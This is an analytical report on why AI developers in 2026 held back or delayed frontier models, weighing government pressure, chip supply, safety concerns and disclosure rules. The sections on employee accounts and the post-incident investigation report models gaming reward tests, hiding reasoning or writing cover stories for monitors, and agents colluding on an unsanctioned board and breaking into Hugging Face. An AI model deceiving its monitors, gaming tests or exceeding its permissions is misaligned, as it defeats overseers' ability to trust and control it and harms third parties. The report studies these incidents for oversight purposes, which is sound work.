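The government's effect on timing is clearest for Fable. Anthropic was already selling the model when the directive arrived, and it resumed sales the day after the controls ended. Neither its chip supply nor its own view of the risk can explain the interruption.

Any estimate of how long the government's request delayed GPT-5.6 depends on Altman's statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26. The statement is credible because OpenAI complained publicly while it still needed the government's goodwill. If OpenAI was ready for an open launch, it would also have had enough chips for one. But OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release in its announcement, and outside specialists kept attacking the model's safeguards during the preview. OpenAI might therefore have set some limits at first even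 without the government's request.

The government had requested the limits on the standard version of Sol, but the same announcement included another restriction that came from a lack of capacity. OpenAI planned to offer a faster version in July, running at up to 750 tokens per second on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, but only to selected customers while it added capacity.

The government's motive is harder to establish. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court. Gizmodo suspected that the June 12 action had little to do with safety, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

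Ten days after the directive, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model that rivalled Mythos, and met much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). That looks like unequal treatment, but anyone could use Fable, whereas OpenAI presented its update as part of its work with security companies and researchers.

The request over GPT-5.6 is evidence that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation, because officials also restricted a competitor's model in the same month. They treated OpenAI more gently, though, making a request before launch instead of issuing an order afterwards.

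### The compute that safety work uses

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work across many prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the searches used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is equivalent to running about 970 A100s for 30 days.

This is a small amount for OpenAI. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, which makes the total about 230,000 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $500,000. All the computing power OpenAI was estimated to have at the end of 2025 could have supplied those hours in about eight minutes. The search alone can't have left the company short of chips to serve customers.

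Safeguards that run while people use a model could need much more compute, because the amount they use grows with traffic. Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor the model's internal calculations as it answers, and others that check the text it produces. In higher-risk cases, a warning pauses the answer while "a larger reasoning model" reviews the conversation. OpenAI did not give that model's size in its announcement, and "larger" may only mean larger than the classifiers.

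Suppose a request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and reading a token costs a third as much as writing one. The request then costs as much as writing about 3,700 tokens. A reviewer that reads the whole conversation and writes 500 tokens of its own does the equivalent of writing 3,500. The extra load depends on how often reviews happen and how expensive the reviewer is:

| Share of requests reviewed | Extra load if the reviewer costs the same per token | Extra load if it costs five times as much |
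|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 48% |

These shares are invented, and the real ones could change a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

A developer whose chips are already fully used would have to turn away about 9% of requests to absorb a 10% increase in load, wait for more hardware, or settle for less accurate safeguards that need less compute. If it waited, it could correctly attribute the delay both to safety, since it would not release the model without the misuse reviews, and to a lack of capacity. Either more chips or a way of catching misuse that uses less compute would end the delay.

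Testing before release can likewise depend on how many chips are available. If the work divides easily among machines, 700,000 GPU-hours take 29 days on 1,000 chips but three days on 10,000. A developer that uses most of its chips to serve customers may therefore need longer to finish its safety tests. More chips do not shorten the time people need to study the results and fix problems.

Some safeguards save compute instead. When Fable's classifiers block a request, it goes to Opus 4.8, which probably uses less compute. But Anthropic also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research when the controls ended.

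### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

The main argument for the arrangement, as for Project Glasswing, is that defenders should have powerful models before attackers do. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, describes this head start as the order's aim but expects it to be hard to use, because finding flaws is often easier than getting patches installed everywhere.

Thirteen days is short for that purpose, since users took nine weeks to install a patch in the game-theoretic model of Mythos described earlier. The preview makes more sense as time for officials to test GPT-5.6's safeguards, which was the reason Axios' source gave.

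Critics answer that the government now licenses models without admitting it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one, because the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI was free to refuse the request over GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market.

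People closer to the administration made similar criticisms. Dean Ball, who had advised it on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. An essay in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order's voluntary programme an involuntary preapproval system.

The White House says decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to accept for Fable and Mythos, since Lutnick's letters first required a licence and then withdrew the requirement. The claim is more defensible for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI was already working with officials before the government acted against Anthropic. Fear of similar treatment therefore cannot be the only reason OpenAI cooperated, though it may explain why the company accepted terms it disliked.

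Many of the critics still want the government to have a role. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair process. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a sound basis for regulation but faults it for not being mandatory. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the restriction is disclosed and courts can review it. Conner warns that without these limits, a president could secretly favour one company over another or give a political ally early access to a new model.

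### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models. It therefore does not cover Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, however capable they are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret in September.

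Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and later sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked for the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework. On October 30, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. It did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

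The government had to provide an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government claimed exemptions for that document covering classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

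In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that follows it may share a model with foreign governments. Developers that have the text can plan around it, but when a new model goes to a few organisations first, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer chose to limit the release itself or agreed to do so with the government.

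## Evidence about models kept inside: published results and staff accounts

Outsiders learn about unreleased models mainly when a company publishes something a model has done, or when people who know the company's work talk. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic solved famous mathematical problems with models that outsiders could not buy, and more than two dozen people told a reporter about doubts inside the companies that they could safely release their strongest models. The mathematical results are good evidence of what the models can do, but not of why the companies kept them. Employees know more about the reasons, but they usually speak anonymously, and outsiders can rarely check their accounts.

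### OpenAI's October mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent.

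Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, were full solutions. That is 6% of the problems OpenAI had tried. Another 27% of the results settled special cases. Only 78 results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim and that a computer can sometimes find by searching. Most of the others needed a general argument.

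One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the line at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of the zeros in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

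OpenAI did not obtain this result by its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation than the others.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on October 7 because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

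### Checking a proof without the model

Many of the papers came with a second version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every step must follow from the axioms, an earlier result or a rule of logic. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Anyone can download the file and run this check, so readers can verify the proof without access to the model or trust in OpenAI.

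People still have to read the formal statement, because Lean can't check whether it expresses the problem mathematicians had in mind. Reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof. The zeta function paper runs to 199 pages, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results in October. The other 58% still depended at least partly on expert readers, who can also verify proofs, though more slowly. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI privately asked a group of mathematicians to verify an earlier model's proof about points in the plane. One of them, Will Sawin, later improved the construction without needing the model.

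According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic mathematician had by late November used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the full Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof contains the final argument but not the search that led to it. To judge how good the model is, readers also need to know how often it failed, how much computation it used, and who chose the problems.

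Mathematicians had asked for this information a week before the October release. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, and they chose to set up an independent, unpaid group instead. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. OpenAI met its requests in part:

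| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI published in October |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | A description of it as an "internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten proofs |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| The time and estimated cost of each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |

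The total matters because a success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, about five times the rate in October. A mathematician can't tell from either figure how likely the model is to solve a particular new problem.

In August, OpenAI published ten results from another unreleased model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

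Counting failed attempts also raises the cost per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the October average of three hours corresponds to 1 million to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each of the 372 results.

Human choices can also give a model a useful hint. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The system proved that a smooth solution to the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. OpenAI had started work after hearing rumours on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems.

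Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts the dispute that followed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had studied the problem for almost a year using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he received no answer about whether it had trained on their Codex sessions.

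The Lean check confirms the proof regardless, but it can't show whether OpenAI's system would have approached the problem in the same way, or at all, if the company had heard nothing.

Success in mathematics also reveals little about how well a model does ordinary work, such as drafting a contract or maintaining a company's software. Developers can train and test models more easily where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, easily beat GPT-4.5 at competition mathematics but lost to it on one coding benchmark. The October results therefore show a large gap between public and internal models in mathematics, but they don't establish its size in other areas.

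### A stronger model or more computation

Customers may be unable to get a company's internal result because the company used an unreleased model, or because it gave a released model more test-time compute than any customer plan allows. OpenAI's o3 preview in 2024 involved some of both. Limited serving compute is more of an obstacle to offering the extra test-time compute, because a company can sell a stronger model with ordinary limits but can't give millions of people a thousand attempts at every question.

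Four results from the summer and autumn of 2026 differ in both respects:

| Result | Access to the model at the time | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography, July | Claude Mythos Preview, limited access | $100,000 in tokens |
| OpenAI's ten mathematics results, around August 1 | Unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra | About $2,000 in tokens |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September | Unreleased | 10,000 agents, costing millions of dollars |
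| OpenAI's October release | Unreleased | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, on average |

The $2,000 figure comes from OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and uses the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Willison reads it as the cost per problem. The model that produced the results went on sale about five weeks later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), so the results previewed a coming product.

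The Navier–Stokes proof is the hardest to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". But the company also used a swarm of 10,000 agents, according to a Scientific American passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The agents reached a solution after about 88 hours. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6 Astra would have got with the same number of agents and the same time.

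In October, the same model worked mostly alone, with no more computation than a ChatGPT Pro subscriber could plausibly use in an afternoon, so its results are better evidence that the model itself was stronger than anything on sale. A direct test would be to run GPT-6 Astra on the same 4,000 problems with the same computation. By the rough estimate above, that would cost an outside group up to $4 million if Astra's tokens were priced similarly.

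The October work needed very few chips. At 1 million to 20 million tokens each, 4,000 attempts would use 4 billion to 80 billion tokens. A single rack running the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculations could produce that many in 1 to 23 days, ignoring the slowdown from long reasoning. A company very short of serving compute could therefore still have published all of these papers.

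Selling access to the model would take more compute, but a restricted release seems feasible. If 100,000 people each asked it one question of this difficulty a day, the same calculation gives between 29 and 580 racks. The upper figure is about 12% of OpenAI's estimated serving compute at the end of 2025. With a million daily questions, the upper estimate would exceed all of it. These estimates depend on the model's size, which OpenAI has not disclosed, but they suggest that a chip shortage would have done more to limit the model's use than to prevent any release.

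### Why developers publish first

OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing before release. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, posted on September 21, it said that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that its progress had surprised the company's own mathematicians, who had discussed how best to inform other mathematicians so that the field could prepare and adapt. In October, OpenAI added in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the results should enable further progress and that testing internal models on mathematics would help it develop tools for scientists.

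Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes. In February, OpenAI shared an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that attempts at such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

In the October announcement, OpenAI's only remark about why customers still had to wait was that it was "working to responsibly release the model". That suggests safety work, but the phrase could cover tests of the model's behaviour, safeguards against misuse, or the preparation that any new product needs. The announcement did not cite a shortage of chips.

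The model was also very new, as OpenAI had begun training it on August 28, less than six weeks before the October release. The company's GPT-6 Astra had taken about five weeks to go from published results to general availability, so a similar wait needed no special explanation. The delay looked more significant by November 24, when Mills still described the model as unreleased, nearly three months after training began.

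AGMAI suspected another motive and urged laboratories not to use mathematical results as "marketing vehicles to promote their models". The suspicion is reasonable, because a famous proof advertises a model before customers can compare it with its rivals. Competition for credit can also hurry publication. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, while Buckmaster was releasing a version of the earlier work.

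The group objected mainly to the private use of the models. It asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians couldn't use, and warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field" (quoted by Constantin). *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Straits Times, describes mathematicians as divided between excitement and alarm. Some feared for peer review and the value of graduate study.

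OpenAI replied that evaluating its internal models on mathematics was important, in effect saying it would continue. Private testing gives companies' own staff the first chance at every open problem, but if companies stopped, outsiders would lose some of the best evidence about how strong unreleased models are. AGMAI partly allowed for this loss by asking companies that do obtain significant results to publish them as soon as possible.

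### What researchers expected in 2025

Interviews can address motive more directly. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and asked whether companies would release a model that could meaningfully contribute to AI research or keep it for themselves. They published the study in March 2026.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The researchers found seven participants through papers on self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and referrals. People found in these ways are more likely than most researchers to have thought about secret AI systems, and perhaps to expect them.

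Severin Field, the first author, read the transcripts and grouped the reasons people gave. Claude then classified each person's overall position from an anonymised transcript, with "unsure" allowed. No second researcher coded the reasons independently, so nobody measured how much the grouping depended on Field's judgement.

Of the 20 people who answered the release question clearly, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, 4 expected public deployment, and 6 gave mixed answers. Three of those 6 thought it would vary by company. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of all 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced coding or research systems "increasingly" for internal use. This higher count may include some of the mixed answers, since its wording is looser.

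The reasons ranged more widely than the headline result:

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| A released model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Compute is limited | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could misuse or copy the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| The government would step in | Release | 7 |
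| The company's business model or culture favours openness | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers can find more valuable uses | Release | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | Release | 3 |

One person could raise several reasons, including some on each side, so these numbers are not vote counts. One doctoral student cited both cost and the risk of distillation. The numbers still show that compute was already a common explanation in 2025. The argument was about opportunity cost, as participants thought chips would be worth more to the company's own research than to customers.

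One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this should sell the compute only if customers would pay more than $1 million for the output.

Participants who expected release thought that companies could not afford so much secrecy. A startup founder said that laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading company argued that laboratories know little about most other fields and would gain more by selling AI to people who know those fields. These arguments are strongest against withholding everything, and are compatible with selling a slightly weaker model.

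The participants were forecasting what would happen with future models, and did not report which models their employers had at the time. Events since then fit the mixed answers best. By July 2026, research led by AI systems used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute, while the company was selling Claude Fable 5. Companies had released some research-capable models but held back their strongest ones. This does not show that the participants were right about the reasons, since a company might have done the same out of fear of misuse.

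### What employees described in November 2026

Mills's November 24 report for Axios draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be sold safely.

The first technical reason the sources gave concerns reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model when it passes a test. A capable model can learn to get the reward by cheating, including by bypassing a safety restriction. More of this training makes models better at difficult tasks but can also make them better at cheating.

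Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning for signs that it is planning something it should not. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning altogether or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher expected much smarter models to trick people, and many existing safety methods to stop working as a result.

Some employees thought that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to use future frontier models only inside the companies. Outsiders might then benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The October papers already worked somewhat like this, since mathematicians received the model's proofs but could not use the model.

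In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that it had stronger models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security.

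#### How far to trust the sources

This account's claim that unreleased models are much stronger is well supported, at least in mathematics, by proofs that anyone can check. Its claim that they are hard to control has only some support from public incidents. Mills attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Senior people have voiced similar worries under their own names. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

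It is much harder to judge how common the fear is. More than two dozen sources is a large number for a news report, but they included people outside the companies, and Mills does not give a breakdown. "Many employees" could mean a large minority or most of the safety researchers. Alarmed people also have more reason to contact a journalist than people who think the work is going well.

The sources may have their own interests. People who want more money for safety research or slower development benefit from an alarming story. A warning that a model is too powerful to sell also makes its developer look far ahead, but that doesn't explain well why employees told Mills that their executives were out of touch and might put profits first. Those remarks embarrass the companies, so they are more credible as evidence of what the employees believe.

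Employees can still be wrong about why a model was released or held back. A safety researcher may know that a model deceived its monitors in a test but not have attended the meeting where executives decided on its release. Those executives may have considered chip forecasts, prices and competitors' plans that the researcher never saw. The account is therefore strong evidence that employees were debating safety, but weaker evidence that safety decided whether any particular model was released.

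#### From chips to control

In August 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI could not offer its better models because it lacked capacity, and limited compute came up in ten of the 25 interviews that summer and autumn. By November 2026 the emphasis had changed, and the debate Mills describes was mainly about whether people could control the models.

One possible reason for the difference is that the models had changed. More chips can't fix a system that breaks into other companies' computers during a test. The companies had also added a great deal of hardware in the meantime. But the difference may partly reflect who was speaking, since Altman was raising money for data centres, and a report about safety naturally drew on people who worry about safety. Employees who plan data-centre capacity might have given a different account.

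How a company uses a model internally can help show why it has limited the model's release. A developer worried only about misuse by customers can let its staff use the model freely. A developer short of chips will also use it internally, on the work where it is most valuable. A developer that distrusts the model itself should also restrict use by its own staff and agents, because an uncontrolled model can do damage from inside the company.

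The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI gave thousands of agents access to its new model within days of starting to train it, which suggests that any distrust of the model did not prevent heavy internal use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before its staff could widely use Mythos Preview, and later accepted a delay in pre-training. Neither precaution makes sense as a response to a shortage of serving compute. The delay may have been meant to prevent theft of the model, to contain the model, or both.

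## What outsiders can test, measure and require to be disclosed

Staff accounts like those Mills collected suggest that companies have much stronger models than they sell, but don't measure the difference. Outsiders can test released models as much as they like. They usually need the developer's permission to examine anything stronger, unless a law or the developer's own policy requires it to publish something.

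### How far open models trail closed ones

The most common comparisons are between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which run only on their developers' servers. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From January 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap is equivalent to a lag of four months, slightly longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

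The length of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI compares many samples of possible scores. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model does better in at least 5% of the samples, which is a lenient test. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives a lag of six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

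Other researchers used different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose data is not publicly accessible. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity.

| What the researchers measured | Estimated lag of open models |
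|---|---|
| ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| ECI, stricter rule for catching up | 6 months |
| Intelligence Index, the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities, since developers can prepare a model for a known type of test. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that Chinese laboratories can currently keep up on any task they can turn into a training exercise like one of Artificial Analysis's tests.

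The lag also changes over time. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out how and close the gap. An estimate made just after a jump will show a longer lag than one made a few months later.

### The missing internal models

All of these figures compare released models. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, which excludes any model that a company has kept internal. Open models are therefore further behind the best internal models than these figures show, by roughly the time that developers use their models before releasing them.

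Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the public got the closely related Claude Fable 5 on June 9. If an open model matched Fable on October 9, it would be four months behind the best public model, but Anthropic's staff would have had a similar model seven and a half months earlier. The second figure is approximate because Fable came from an updated version of Mythos and may have been better than the version staff used in February.

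Even a released model may be unavailable when someone compares models. The June estimate in the table used scores collected on June 17, when Fable 5 led the closed models with 60 points and GLM-5.2 had 51. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable from all customers five days earlier because of the US export controls.

The gap between Anthropic's public and internal models can be estimated more directly from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The chart, published in a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, scores the company's public models and snapshots of its internal ones on a capability index called AECI. It dates each internal snapshot from when most employees could use it. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February to late September 2026. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after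 allowing for the weeks when Fable was off the market.

On Epoch AI's index, 8 points corresponded to four months of progress. At that rate, 5 points on this index would be about two and a half months, but this is a rough estimate because the two scales may differ. The average also doesn't show large changes in the gap, which must have narrowed when Fable went on sale. It also excludes any time when only a small team inside Anthropic had a model, and including that time would make the gap larger.

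The estimate covers one company, and outsiders could make it only because someone had published scores for models they couldn't use. Nobody has published a comparable series for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* points out that a two-month gap between what insiders and outsiders know could mean far more if AI progress speeds up.

### Testing by invitation

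The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models by agreement with their developers. On December 1, 2026, it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which also covers the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Specialists had reviewed the network's security design, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. Each model had to find its own route and use it without human help.

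*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-run company.

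AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. Ordinary customers could not have repeated the tests, because only OpenAI can switch off the safeguards on a model that runs on its servers. Both Astra models were already on sale when AISI published its results, but the public could use them only with the safeguards on, so the tests revealed a second kind of hidden ability.

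Developers can also decline to take part. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it had given access to similar organisations in the United States. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. The decision led to fears that American developers were becoming more protectionist.

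A shortage of serving compute is unlikely to explain AISI's exclusion, since one testing body needs few chips and Anthropic was already supplying American testers. The exclusion mattered more than it would have for a model on general release, because Mythos 5.1 launched on September 1 for approved partners only and AISI couldn't buy access to test it afterwards.

Commercial testers face the same problem. Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its Intelligence Index on October 28, 2026, while only selected users could try the model. It scored nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, Google's previous model. An independent score like this is better evidence than one chosen by the developer. But a company can run similar tests itself before deciding whom to invite, and it has little reason to invite anyone if the model does badly. Outside scores for unreleased models are therefore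 likely to come disproportionately from models that their developers want to show.

The terms on which a developer consents to a test determine which version of the model the tester receives, how long the tester has, how much computation the model may use on each task, and whether the tester can read the model's reasoning. They may also limit what the tester can publish. A weak result can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the tester had too little time or computation to bring it out. A strong result is easier to interpret because it shows that the model can do the task.

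None of these tests shows why a company has held a model back. AISI can establish that a model is dangerous without safeguards, which makes fear of misuse a reasonable motive, but it does not learn how many chips the company has or what else the company could do with them.

### Investigation after an incident

Developers have occasionally let outsiders see more after something went wrong. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for a total of six days. They published Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, about six weeks after the period they studied.

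The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Benchmarks cannot provide this kind of evidence, because they measure performance on tasks chosen in advance. The investigators could study unexpected behavior by internal systems, which bears directly on whether a developer has reason to distrust its own model.

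The terms of the visit still limited what the investigators could find out. They concentrated on the week from July 7 to July 13, and their scope excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove information from the published account. The investigators wrote that, apart from exceptions they had marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

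That statement makes the account more credible, but it covers only material the investigators had seen. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because the attack had harmed another company and was already public. A developer whose agents misbehaved without affecting anyone outside the company would be under less pressure to invite investigators.

### When a company's own policy requires it to publish

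A developer normally publishes a system card when it releases or announces a model, so outsiders learn little from these cards about models that are still secret.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy goes further, because it also covers some internal models. In version 3.0, which was in force when Anthropic developed Mythos Preview, the company promised to publish a general Risk Report every three to six months. It would publish a discussion of a new model sooner if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, or if it internally deployed one that posed "significant risks" beyond those of its public models. For internal deployments, it had 30 days to publish the discussion.

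*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, an online post, argues that the company probably broke the first commitment. Anthropic published its discussion on April 7, the day it announced Mythos, but several of its partners had already been using the model for weeks. Anthropic seems to have regarded the April release as a public deployment, although it went only to the launch partners and about 40 other organisations. According to the post, there is no principled reason why access for those 40 organisations should count as public when earlier access for companies such as Microsoft and Google did not.

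Anthropic could answer that the first partners were in a limited research preview. The policy did not define public deployment, so outsiders cannot tell from its text whether such a preview counts.

The case that Anthropic broke the 30-day rule is weaker. Anthropic published its discussion 42 days after staff started using Mythos, but the 30 days began only when the company determined that the model qualified. The discussion was on time if Anthropic made that determination on or after March 8, and the policy didn't say when it had to make one. It is also unclear whether Mythos qualified. Anthropic had rated its risk of misaligned behaviour above that of earlier models, but the higher risk may still not have been significant.

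Under the policy, models used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" would always qualify. Anthropic used Mythos extensively as an autonomous agent, including in research, but it was again up to the company to judge whether that use met the definition. Even a developer that had promised to report on internal models could therefore use its strongest one for six weeks before the public learned of the risks, arguably without breaking its own rules.

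### Legal duties on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to internal use of AI models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained with the most computing power must publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

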